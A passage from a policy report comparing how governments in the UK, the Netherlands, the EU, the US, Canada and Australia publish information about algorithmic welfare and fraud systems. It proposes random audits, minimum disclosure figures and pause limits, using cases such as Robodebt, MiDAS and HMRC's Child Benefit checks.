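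| Robodebt | April 2015 | End of 2016, public criticism | November 2019 | Over 4½ years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013, risk model | August 2017, Ombudsman | January 2021 | 7 to 8 years |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | June 2023, live pilot | March 2022, Participation Council | November 2023 | About 5 months |
| HMRC's Child Benefit rollout | August 2025 | October 2025, calls from families | End of October 2025 | Up to 3 months |

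In the three slow cases, the authorities demanded repayment of money that people had received, sometimes years earlier. HMRC stopped current payments, so families noticed quickly and telephoned. Amsterdam had planned from the start to measure errors. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but a missing payment would plausibly come to light sooner than a false debt from years ago.

In Michigan and Australia, most of the delay came after the first outside warning. Australia took almost three years to act after heavy public criticism began. The Netherlands took more than three years to act after the Ombudsman's report, and the risk model had already been in use for about four years when that report came out. Publishing error figures earlier might have shortened the time between warning and admission by making the warnings harder to dismiss, but officials who had disregarded their own lawyers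 might have disregarded the figures too.

Any such table also leaves out undiscovered failures, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. Suppose harmful systems take a whole number of years from one to ten to come to light, with each equally likely. The true average is 5.5 years. But a researcher looking in 2026 at systems that began in 2020 can find only the 60% exposed within six years, and their average delay is 3.5 years.

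The same problem affects comparisons of what exposed each system. Redden and colleagues searched press reports, so they were more likely to find systems that journalists had investigated. A faulty tool that an agency quietly dropped, or still uses, would probably not be on their list, which they acknowledge may be incomplete. Researchers also cannot use the 61 cases to estimate what share of systems fail, because most of the public bodies in the study published no list of the systems they used.

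## What registers and reporting laws require

When agencies don't publish a list of their algorithmic systems, outsiders often learn that a system exists only after it has gone wrong. Several governments now keep algorithm registers, which are public lists where agencies describe the systems they use. Some also require agencies to write an impact assessment describing a system's risks, usually before using it. Outsiders can't learn from either document how many people a system has harmed unless the agency also has to publish figures on how its decisions turned out. As of December 2026, the main rules for public agencies in the UK, the Netherlands, the EU, the US, Canada and Australia rarely require such figures.

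### The UK's recording standard

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) is a template for describing tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. A short first part explains the tool in plain language. The second part covers who is responsible for the tool, how staff use it, how people can appeal, and what data and models it relies on. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

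Two of the fields could contain useful figures. One covers how often the agency uses the tool and on what scale. The other covers the model's performance, for which the agency can choose its own metrics. The guidance includes precision (the hit rate) as a suggested metric and a request to describe any tests for bias, but an agency can complete the field without giving an error rate.

The guidance illustrates this with an invented council that allocates school places by algorithm. The example record for the council gives a volume of about 3,000 decisions a year. It also states that the council counts successful appeals and decisions overridden by staff, but it gives neither number.

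In February 2024 the government announced that all central departments would have to use the standard. The government only encourages other public bodies, such as councils, to do so. The requirement is government policy and has no basis in statute. Even so, publication sped up. Trendall reports that there were 125 records by April 2026, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025. Without a count of the tools in use, nobody can say what share of them these records cover.

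In its record for the Universal Credit advances model, DWP withheld 17 fields, including the scale of use and the model's name. It cited section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime. DWP followed the guidance in publishing an incomplete record rather than none.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told PublicTechnology that departments risk "marking their own homework" when they redact records. Someone whose freedom of information request is refused can complain to a regulator. The recording standard uses the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions but includes no similar way to complain about redactions. An outsider could still request the redacted details under the Act and challenge a refusal, but that can take months or years. This gap doesn't affect payment decisions, which claimants can appeal "as standard", according to DWP's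 record. There is no separate process for cases the model selected, the record adds.

DWP filled in the performance field, mainly with a relative measure of effectiveness and the median delay, as the guidance allows. If DWP restored all 17 redacted fields, outsiders would learn much more about the model's data and scale, but they still wouldn't know what share of its flags were wrong.

### The Dutch register

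The Netherlands launched its national register in 2022 and has far more entries. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 descriptions the previous July. Agencies had classed 41 of the systems as high-risk AI, 653 as "impactful algorithms" and 757, just over half, as "other algorithms", which presumably matter less to the people affected.

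The dashboard also allows a rough estimate of coverage. Just under 200 of the country's 342 municipalities had published at least one description. Amsterdam had published 69 and Utrecht 45, but Maastricht, Dordrecht and Zwolle had published none. A small municipality may have nothing to register, but this is less plausible for cities of this size, since Dutch municipalities administer welfare among other services.

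The interior ministry aims for 1,600 descriptions in 2026, according to NL Digital Government, a government website. The register grew by about 27 descriptions a month between December and May, and would need only about 21 a month from June to reach the target. But a vague description counts toward the target as much as a good one.

The central government's audit service examined the quality of 37 register entries from ten national bodies. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports the results, which came out in October. Agencies almost always filled in the administrative fields correctly. In the field for weighing a system's pros and cons, they listed almost only advantages. They left the impact assessment field empty in two-thirds of entries, and outsiders couldn't follow a third of the entries at all. Five of the ten bodies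 had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought from suppliers. The sample is small and includes no municipalities, so these shares may not hold for the whole register.

A second audit examined how eight national bodies used the government's guide to the rules on algorithms. Only two of the algorithms examined had measurable indicators linked to their purpose. This is a bigger obstacle than an empty field in the register, because an agency that doesn't measure results has none to publish, even if it is required to.

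Agencies may also be discarding the records they would need to count their errors. In a study of software that selects cases for checking, agencies told the researchers that they didn't keep or share the selections. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, in its June 2026 response to the study, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), regards this as largely a safeguard, since a stored flag could harm someone in a later, unrelated decision. But an agency that keeps no record of its flags, even as anonymous totals, can't work out afterwards how many were wrong.

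The same agencies said their decisions didn't mention that software had selected the case, although some were working on adding this. A person who doesn't know an algorithm was involved has no reason to look it up in a register. The ministry cautions that the study was limited and doesn't represent all agencies.

### Registration without a legal duty

Members of the Dutch parliament have repeatedly complained that agencies were slow to fill the register, and asked the government to consider a legal duty to register algorithms. In September 2025 the government replied that such a duty was "not (yet)" opportune (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). It said that the register had grown from 675 to 1,000 algorithms since January, and that departments had promised to register their high-risk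 AI by the end of the year. It also wanted to develop the guide to the rules into standards that auditors could check, and had commissioned the two audits.

Some agencies registered their systems without a law requiring it. In June 2025, the Dutch social affairs ministry (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid) reported that the Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions, had published every algorithm it knew of in the two more serious categories. This excludes any algorithms the bank didn't know about, which is an important limit because many bodies have no procedure for software they buy.

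Other agencies have been slower. On 5 December 2026 the Dutch benefits office, which was at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal, was still using an unregistered algorithm to find parents who might have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The office has used it since 2022. The algorithm is meant to help parents. Those it selects can get a personal adviser who helps them report changes in time, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. But the Court of Audit, the national spending watchdog, warned in May 2025 that colleagues who look for benefit abuse could read the advisers' notes. Parents deciding whether to accept an adviser would want to know about this access, but they can't find it in the register.

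A legal duty would still need exemptions. The Dutch competition and consumer regulator told NL Digital Government that it describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms because full details could undermine its oversight of companies. DWP makes the same argument about fraud, but in both cases it is a weak reason to withhold a count of mistakes.

### Do registers help watchdogs?

*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) is based on interviews with 27 people about the Dutch registers and an analysis of 33 policy documents. The interviewees included staff of public organisations that fill the registers and of groups that might use them, such as regulators and campaigning organisations. The study found that public organisations disclose information selectively, and that neither regulators nor outside watchdogs currently find the registers useful.

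Nieuwenhuizen also found a potential benefit inside the agencies and calls it a disciplining effect. To write an entry, somebody has to find out which systems the agency uses, who is responsible for each one and whether anyone has assessed its risks. An agency might discover a problem this way even if no outsider reads the entry. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations.

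Interviews can show that such an effect could exist, but they are a poor way to measure its size. People who have spent months on a register may also be inclined to think it did some good. The later audit gives some reason for doubt, because the impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries. Some of those agencies may have made an assessment and not mentioned it. If most did not make one, then agencies can publish entries without the self-examination that is supposed to be the benefit.

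The register has roughly doubled in size since the study came out, so watchdogs may find it more useful now. They can at least use it to learn which systems to ask about. The journalists who audited Amsterdam's Smart Check got what they needed by asking the city directly, and the model's register entry still doesn't include the pilot results.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will soon make registration a legal duty for some systems. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding whether someone gets a public benefit and whether to reduce, stop or reclaim it. As adopted, the Act (European Union, 2024) requires public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go in a section the public can't see.

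These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. The rules for high-risk uses such as benefit decisions now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards.

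Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* notes that the duty to register systems in the database still formally applied from 2 August 2026. The duty probably has little effect yet, because the main rules on high-risk systems don't apply for another year. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

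The Act's other main duty for public bodies is a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt* that the Dutch data protection authority has told organisations to start preparing now. An agency must describe how it will use the system, how often, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them and how people can complain. It must do this before first use, so the assessment can't include evidence from actual use. The agency then sends its findings to a regulator and puts a summary in the database.

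The public may also see some accuracy figures. Suppliers of high-risk systems must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, and the instructions for benefit systems also go in the database. These figures are test results, however, and Amsterdam's experience shows how far a live system's performance can differ from them.

The Act will produce figures from actual use, but most of them will not be public. Suppliers must monitor how their systems perform after sale and report serious incidents to regulators, including breaches of fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments loosened the paperwork. The European Commission must now issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2027, instead of adopting a binding template, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The law firm adds that suppliers who judge a listed system not to be high-risk must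 still register it, though with less information than before. Registration is still useful because it lets outsiders see who has claimed the exemption.

### The United States and Canada

The Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law, requires US federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year for five years. The White House budget office (OMB) sets the details. Its 2025 guidance requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that didn't, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

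An inventory entry mainly shows whether an agency has taken these steps. It can show that the agency monitors a system and offers an appeal, but not how many decisions were wrong or how many appeals succeeded. The guidance requires someone outside the project to review the impact assessment, but that reviewer can work for the same agency.

The inventories also omit many of the systems that matter most to people on benefits. States run unemployment insurance and food assistance, and the federal reporting duty doesn't apply to states. Even if it did, a system like Michigan's MiDAS could fall outside OMB's definition of AI, which excludes hand-coded software.

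Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which also covers systems without AI, comes closer to requiring useful figures. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. Systems at higher levels are subject to stricter requirements, such as outside peer review and, at the top two levels, having a person make the final decision. The department must publish the assessment and update it when the system changes.

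The directive also requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently each system meets the programme's objectives. Among the national rules for public agencies compared here, this is the clearest requirement for evidence from actual use. But it measures success against the agency's own objectives. HMRC could have met such a requirement for its Child Benefit checks by publishing the savings and the 14:1 return, without counting the families whose payments it wrongly stopped. The directive also requires departments to monitor for unfair outcomes, but doesn't specify an error rate they must publish. It is government policy, so departments that ignore it answer to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it, rather than to a court applying a statute.

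### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, departments would explain in plain language on their websites where they use automation, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Commission also wanted a body with the power to audit these systems for fairness and bias.

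Amendments that parliament made to the Privacy Act in 2024 impose a narrower duty from 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The term "computer program" covers programs that do simple arithmetic as well as AI. But an agency can comply without publishing its rules or any figures.

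### What online platforms have to report

The strongest publication duties in this comparison apply to companies that remove posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish regular reports on content moderation. Each report must give the number of complaints about moderation decisions, the median time taken to decide them, and how often the platform reversed its decisions. If the platform uses automation, the report must also give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by EU language and pay for a yearly independent audit, and they can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

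The comparison is limited because a platform makes millions of similar decisions, and moderators can re-examine a sample of posts much faster than caseworkers can re-examine benefit claims. Still, it shows that legislators can demand an error rate from reluctant organisations.

A reported error rate depends on what the platform counts as an error. Suppose a platform automatically removes 1 million posts and 50,000 of the removals are wrong. If it counts an error only when a user complains and wins, and this happens in one in ten of the wrongful removals, it will report 5,000 errors, or 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%. Appeal statistics undercount errors in the same way, but the label "error rate" adds the danger that readers will mistake this figure for the true rate.

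The Act also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) compared all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days with the platforms' own reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The researchers partly blamed the database's structure, which didn't always suit what platforms needed to report. New systems often start badly, and the EU has since introduced standard templates for the reports. The inconsistencies came to light because two sets of figures on the same decisions were public, whereas public agencies seldom publish any figures on theirs.

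### The rules side by side

In the table, the columns from volume to group differences show what organisations have to publish, not what they may collect internally.

| Regime | Coverage | Legal force | Volume | Error rate | Appeals | Group differences | Independent check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK recording standard | Tools that influence decisions or deal with the public; compulsory only for central departments | Government policy | Yes, unless exempt | Agency chooses the metrics | Process only | Description of any tests | None required | None |
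| Dutch register | Public bodies that take part | Voluntary, with promises to parliament | No | No | No figures | No figures | Audit of 37 entries | None |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk AI | Law | No | Supplier's test results | No figures | Supplier's test results, where appropriate | Regulators | Fines, but each country decides whether public bodies can be fined |
| US AI inventories | Federal agencies' AI | Law and budget office guidance | No | No | Whether a route exists | No | Internal review of high-impact uses | Agency must stop the use, unless waived |
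| Canadian directive | Federal systems that assist or replace judgement | Government policy | Agency chooses | Agency chooses | No figures | No figures | Peer review, except at the lowest level | Internal measures |
| Australian privacy amendments, from 10 December 2026 | Significant decisions involving computer programs | Law | No | No | No | No | Privacy regulator | Action by the regulator |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms' moderation | Law | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reversals | By language, for the largest platforms | Yearly audit of the largest platforms | Up to 6% of turnover |

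When a system's method is wrong, a description of it can be enough to reveal the problem. Anyone who knew that Robodebt relied on income averaging could see that it would create false debts, as Whiteford did in 2017. The same is true of MiDAS's rule on unanswered questionnaires. If the two governments had published those rules before launch, experts could have objected without any statistics. The Royal Commission's proposal to open business rules to scrutiny would have made this possible. The privacy amendments probably wouldn't, because a statement that the department uses tax records to identify overpayments would have been true of Robodebt and sounded harmless.

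Register descriptions are much less useful when the method is defensible and the harm depends on how often it fails. For example, an entry written during HMRC's Child Benefit pilot would have described a careful process, but HMRC changed that process shortly before the rollout. An outsider would have needed an updated entry to learn of the change, and a running count of eligible families whose payments were stopped to learn its effect.

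## Reporting that would let outsiders detect harm

To count wrongly suspended payments, somebody has to establish which suspensions were wrong. Complaints and appeals reveal errors only for people who come forward. A random audit can represent everyone whose payments were suspended, because someone who never saw the agency's letter is as likely to be sampled as someone who hired a lawyer.

### How a random audit works

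The auditor needs a complete list of decisions, sorted into groups such as grants, refusals, flagged cases and unflagged cases, and draws a random sample from each group. Reviewers then decide each sampled case afresh, contacting the person if the file doesn't contain enough information. They shouldn't know what the agency decided, because that could bias them towards the same answer.

The results then need weighting, because the groups differ in size. Take the invented Agency B again, with 90,000 correct grants and 10,000 refusals, 6,000 of them wrong. An auditor who checks 300 of each should find about 180 wrong refusals and no wrong grants. That is 30% of the sample, but refusals are only a tenth of the caseload, so the error rate for all decisions is

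0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 60% = 6%.

If the auditor had instead drawn 600 decisions from the whole caseload, only about 60 would have been refusals. The margin of error on the 60% would have been about 12 percentage points rather than 6.

For an expected error rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the number of cases needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. An error rate near 10%, measured to within two points, takes about 864 cases. The size of the caseload hardly matters unless it is small, so 864 cases are enough for 50,000 decisions or for 5 million. Precision is expensive, though. Measuring the same rate to within one point takes about 3,460 cases.

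For rare errors, auditors can use the rule of three. If they check *n* cases and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/*n*. No errors in 3,000 cases means a rate of at most about 0.1%. In a caseload of 5 million, errors at that rate could still affect 5,000 people.

HMRC could have used this rule in its Child Benefit pilot. If staff had also checked 300 of the roughly 196,000 sampled claimants whom the travel data didn't flag, and found all 300 living in the UK, HMRC could have concluded that the data had missed at most about 2,000 people abroad. By comparison, the pilot caught 2,245 ineligible claimants.

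### Audits of US unemployment claims

US states have run audits like this for decades. U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* has data on paid unemployment claims from 1988, and the audits have covered denied claims since August 2001. Most states check at least 480 payments a year, and the ten with the smallest workloads at least 360. Each also checks about 150 denials of each of three kinds:

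- monetary, where the person had earned too little to qualify
- separation, where the reason was how the job ended, such as quitting or misconduct
- nonseparation, where the reason was something else, such as not looking for work or not reporting income.

In the 2024 round, investigators completed about 46,000 cases, half of them denials.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook No. 395, 5th Edition* (2009) explains how states sample each week's denials. Software sorts the denials by date, picks one at a random position and then takes others at equal intervals. From a list of 118 denials, for instance, a sample of four might be the 8th, 38th, 67th and 97th. The department supplies the random numbers, which makes it hard for a state to choose convenient cases.

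NELP reports, using the department's tables, that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper. The 2023 rate for monetary denials was 11.26%, based on 7,469 cases. There were about 1.43 million such denials, so roughly 161,000 were improper, an estimate that could not have been made from appeal statistics.

The audits can also show where errors arise. Many states must consider an alternative period, usually a more recent one, when someone's earnings in the standard period are too low. The state had recalculated the claimant's earnings without using another period in only 7% of monetary denials, but 56% of those denials were improper, and they made up over a third of all improper monetary denials.

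State results are less precise. Georgia's improper rate for monetary denials was 35% in a sample of 146, and California's was 26% in a sample of 134. The margins of error are seven or eight points, so both states were clearly above the national rate, but the samples are too small to show which state's rate was higher.

California also shows why an error rate needs a definition of what counts as an error. Its auditors found something wrong with 97% of monetary denials. In most of these, the state had mishandled the alternative period, but the claimant had earned too little to qualify anyway.

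These audits probably miss some wrongful denials. In 2024, investigators did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of denial cases, depending on the type of denial, compared with 19% of paid cases. An investigator who relies on the file and the employer may overlook the same facts the agency did. The reviews also aren't blind, since investigators know that every case in the denial sample was denied.

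Overpayments get much more attention than improper denials. Improper unemployment insurance payments totaled about $5.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, a rate of 14.9% (Miller, 2026, *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*). The department's denial audits don't estimate how much money people lost through improper denials. NELP cites a 1998 pilot study that put the loss at over 3% of all regular state benefits paid.

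Michigan's figures show why reports should include audit results alongside measures of speed. According to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*, the state made 89% of first unemployment payments within 21 days in 2025 and resolved most first-level appeals in about 24 days, both better than federal benchmarks. But about 21% of its payments were improper.

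### Did the audits cover Michigan's fraud findings?

The same audit programme was running when MiDAS wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. At least some of those fraud findings should have been eligible for the sample, because the denial audit draws its nonseparation cases from decisions that states must report to the federal government. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Scope of the Quality Review* (2005) lists decisions "made because of misrepresentation, fraud, and/or overpayments" among them.

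Two exclusions could have kept many of Michigan's fraud findings out of the sample. States don't sample redeterminations, in which an agency reopens an earlier decision, and MiDAS went back over claims from the previous six years. States also leave out overpayment notices based on "uncontested earnings" found by matching records, and people who never saw MiDAS's questionnaire had contested nothing. A finding of fraud goes further than an overpayment notice, so the second exclusion may not have applied. Whether the findings entered the sample depends on how Michigan classified them, and there appears to be no public breakdown.

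Even if all the findings were eligible, the audit could easily have missed the problem. Suppose the findings made up a tenth of Michigan's nonseparation denials and 70% of them were wrong, the share the agency later reversed on review. If 10% of the other denials were also wrong, the overall error rate would have been 16% instead of 10%. With 150 cases, the margin of error is about six points, so a reader could have attributed the increase to chance.

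The standard investigators apply is another weakness. The department says its coding of payment errors reflects "the state's law and official (written) policies". If the same standard applied to denials, an investigator might have accepted a fraud finding because it followed the agency's policy on unanswered questionnaires, even though state law required evidence of intent.

An audit programme that examines tens of thousands of cases a year can still miss a disaster in one state. The list of decisions it samples from has to include debts, penalties, reopened cases and decisions made because someone didn't reply. It also has to sample enough penalties to estimate their error rate separately.

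### Food assistance and UK benefits

For quality control in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, states review about 50,000 household files a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of them again, according to Fox 5 New York's *USDA*. When states find an error, they must repay the household or recover the overpayment.

USDA (2026) reports a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, well above the 6% threshold Congress set. Fox 5 Atlanta's *SNAP* reports that the previous year's rate was 10.93%, of which 9.26 points were overpayments and 1.67 were underpayments. The rate covers only households that receive food assistance, so it doesn't count families who were wrongly refused it. States check refusals and terminations for a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate.

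UK fraud and error statistics also mainly measure money paid to people who weren't entitled to it. HMRC estimates Child Benefit overpayments from an analysis of claims. The head of the National Audit Office qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts for two years running, partly because of the level of Child Benefit fraud and error. HMRC is not held to a comparable figure for families whose payments it wrongly stops. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) bases its fraud and error statistics on samples of benefits in payment, so they don't count people it refused outright.

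A payment can also be classed as "improper" even if the right person got the money. In Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, 77.2% of improper payments in 2025 were due to insufficient documentation, according to KFF's *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program*. Some of those patients may have been ineligible, but others were presumably entitled to care and had an incomplete file.

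### A minimum disclosure table

An annual audit is too slow to catch a fault that starts in August and stops thousands of payments by October, so an agency also has to publish regular counts from its own records. The table sets out a minimum for any system that grants, refuses, stops or flags. A service that only issues certificates could publish less, such as counts of requests, completions and corrections.

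In the last column, "inferred from cases" marks lines, or parts of lines, that come from the failures at HMRC, in Michigan and elsewhere rather than from an existing proposal or practice.

| What to publish | What an outsider could infer | Existing model or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at each stage, from application to correction | How many people dropped out or are still waiting | National Audit Office's outcome counts for Child Benefit; the full sequence is inferred from cases |
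| Flags, divided into confirmed, wrong, and closed because the person didn't reply | The hit rate, and how far it depends on silence | Ben Spencer's parliamentary question to DWP; the category for silence is inferred from cases |
| Unresolved cases | The highest and lowest possible final hit rate | National Audit Office's outcome counts |
| Time from wrong decision to correction: the median, and the wait that the slowest tenth exceeded | How long people went without money | National Audit Office's call for measures of claimants' experience; the slowest tenth is inferred from cases |
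| Appeals: decisions open to appeal, appeals made, and reversals | An approximate minimum for wrong decisions, and how rarely people challenge them | DWP's disability benefit bulletin; the EU's rules for online platforms |
| Group breakdowns, as counts | Any error rate for any group, and whether a gap could be chance | Amsterdam's figures for Smart Check |
| Random audit results for grants, refusals, penalties and unflagged cases | The error rate among people who never complained | US unemployment audits; covering penalties and unflagged cases is inferred from cases |
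| Dates of changes to rules, thresholds and checks | Whether a change in the figures followed a change in the system | Canada's duty to update impact assessments; publishing a dated list is inferred from cases |
| Fixed definitions, with a notice when a measure changes or disappears | Whether two periods are comparable | Footnotes in US unemployment audits; the notice of removal is inferred from cases |

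Time to correction may be the hardest figure to report. HMRC said it had no average waiting times because it opened and closed cases on a rolling basis. But an agency needs only the dates each payment stopped and restarted. HMRC reported completing 76% of enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December. It had stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, so about 7% of those families had waited roughly two months or longer, which a median would not show.

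Group counts would let readers do for any system what they can already do for Smart Check, and what DWP's ratios don't allow.

In the Child Benefit case, a dated list of changes would have given the quickest warning, because an entry about the payroll check could have appeared in August 2025, months before the outcome figures settled.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *ETA Advisory File* offers a useful model for definitions and notices. Its template for state audit reports adds a footnote when a state has skipped weeks of sampling or finished too few cases. It adds another when the list from which a state drew its sample differs too much in size from the state's other official returns. Such a difference can reveal that a whole class of decisions is missing, as may have happened with Michigan's fraud findings.

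The same template defines improper denials more narrowly than the department's programme description does. The template counts a denial as improper if the person should have received benefits or was underpaid. The programme description also includes some denials where the stated reason was wrong but the claimant wasn't entitled to benefits for another reason. The broader definition is a reasonable measure of bad decisions, but it gives a higher number than a count of people who lost money.

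### Fraud, privacy and cost

DWP's argument that publishing details helps fraudsters is much weaker for results than for a model's inputs or threshold, and US unemployment insurance provides some evidence that a government can be more open. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* lists public tables that break down errors by cause and point of detection, which reveals more than an audited hit rate would. Nobody can be sure that the tables do no damage, because the programme has a high improper payment rate, but the department evidently thinks they are worth the risk.

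Privacy is a serious problem for small groups. If an office flagged only two people from one country, their neighbours could learn what happened to them from a published count of wrong flags. Hiding the small number may not be enough, because if the table gives 40 wrong flags in total and 38 for everyone else, readers can find the missing number by subtraction. Agencies can round counts, combine several years, or hide a second number to prevent subtraction. These methods lose little information about groups of several hundred, but they make it much harder to study people who belong to two small groups at once. An auditor with access to the files would have to check those cases.

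If each review took four hours at £50 an hour, an audit of 864 cases would cost about £173,000. Five annual audits would cost about £0.9 million, or 3% of the £28 million that HMRC expected to spend on its Child Benefit checks. The Universal Credit advances model saves less than £1.7 million a year, so one audit of that size would cost at least a tenth of the annual savings, and a smaller one would make more sense. Checking 150 cases would cost about £30,000 and measure an error rate near 10% to within five percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a tolerable system from a terrible one. Small municipalities could share reviewers or pool several years of results.

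Larger programmes have less excuse. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* reports that US states already investigate about 24,000 unemployment insurance payments a year. They also investigate roughly as many denials.

### Targets and shared mistakes

Publishing an error rate gives an agency a reason to reduce it, and some ways of doing so hurt people. In SNAP, for example, a state whose payment error rate is above the national rate can owe the federal government money. The state could lower its rate by demanding more documents from everyone. If eligible families then gave up, the payment error rate would not count them, and the state's performance would appear to improve.

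The best protection is to publish wrongful refusals next to wrongful payments and attach similar consequences to both. A target for wrong flags also needs a safeguard, since staff could meet it by recording doubtful cases as confirmed. Random audits make this harder if the reviewers don't work for the team with the target.

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the original staff. One way to estimate how much they miss is to have two people review the same cases separately. Suppose each finds 60 wrong decisions in a sample of 864, and 40 of these are the same. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the errors that the first one found. If that is typical, each found two-thirds of all the errors, and the true number is about

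60 × 60 / 40 = 90.

This works only if the reviewers tend to miss different errors. If both learned the same wrong rule, they will agree and the estimate will be too low. Any number of departmental reviewers could have approved Robodebt's averaged debts, because averaging was the department's method. So someone outside the agency should check whether the rules are lawful, separately from whether staff followed them. USDA's second review of state files protects against lenient state reviewers, but it wouldn't help if the federal rule were wrong.

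### Figures that nobody reads

Mandatory figures can also be of little use. Since 2026, many US health insurers have had to publish how often they refuse to approve treatment in advance, how long they take to decide and how often appeals succeed. These figures are close to several lines of the disclosure table. Yet the health research organisation KFF found that the first reports gave "little insight into what gets approved or denied", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public prior authorization data short on insight*. The data was hard to find, and insurers presented it in different ways. They also combined all treatments into one total, so frequent approvals for one kind of care could hide a high refusal rate for another.

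These faults are mostly avoidable. A government can require a common format and separate figures for each kind of decision, and put every agency's file in one place. An algorithm register would be an obvious place, because it already has an entry for many of the systems.

Most people wouldn't read such files, but a few specialists may be enough to detect harm. NELP used the unemployment audits to trace Georgia's improper denials largely to wrong wage records, and wrote instructions so that advocates could do the same for their own states. It had to combine evidence from several spreadsheets. Better presentation would speed up this work, though it wouldn't oblige a state to fix what the specialists found.

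### Delayed release and confidential access

Some information can safely come out late. An agency could announce at once that it had changed a threshold, and publish the old and new values after a year or when it retires the model. Delay is much harder to justify for the number of wrong suspensions, because that figure is most useful while people are still waiting for their money. An agency worried that early results will mislead can include the unresolved cases and give a range.

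Confidential access lets auditors examine what an agency can never publish, such as individual files or the details of a fraud model. The public benefit depends on what the auditor can report afterwards. The National Audit Office published counts of what happened to each group of Child Benefit claimants, which let readers calculate rates that HMRC had not publicised. The Independent Monitoring Authority saw private data on DWP's treatment of foreign nationals but published mainly its conclusion. Agencies should therefore agree in advance which totals an auditor may release.

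### Limits that trigger a pause

An agency's figures can help protect people sooner if the agency decides beforehand what result would make it stop. In its March 2026 restart, HMRC moved towards this by having a separate team check the handling of every case and by making further growth depend on performance. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC also make clear to its staff how much risk it will accept in such programmes. Publishing a limit would also let outsiders see when HMRC had exceeded it.

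In the pilot, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible. HMRC could have promised to pause the rollout if more than half of the first 200 people whose payments it suspended were eligible. If the true share had still been 39%, the probability of a pause would have been less than one in a thousand. At 59%, the share the rollout eventually reached, it would have been more than 99%, assuming the first 200 cases were typical.

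This rule works only once all 200 cases have finished, because eligible people tend to reply sooner. A check that doesn't depend on replies would be faster. If staff had run payroll checks on the first 200 cases in August 2025, they would have found evidence of UK employment in about 45 of them, judging by the later results. HMRC didn't expand the rollout until mid-September.

Pausing also costs money. When HMRC stopped, it held back about 14,700 matched claims. If 40% were ineligible, it overpaid about £220,000 for each week of delay, some of which it may be able to recover. If the limit is too low, a few unlucky cases would repeatedly stop a useful programme, so the agency should calculate the chance of a false alarm before setting the limit.
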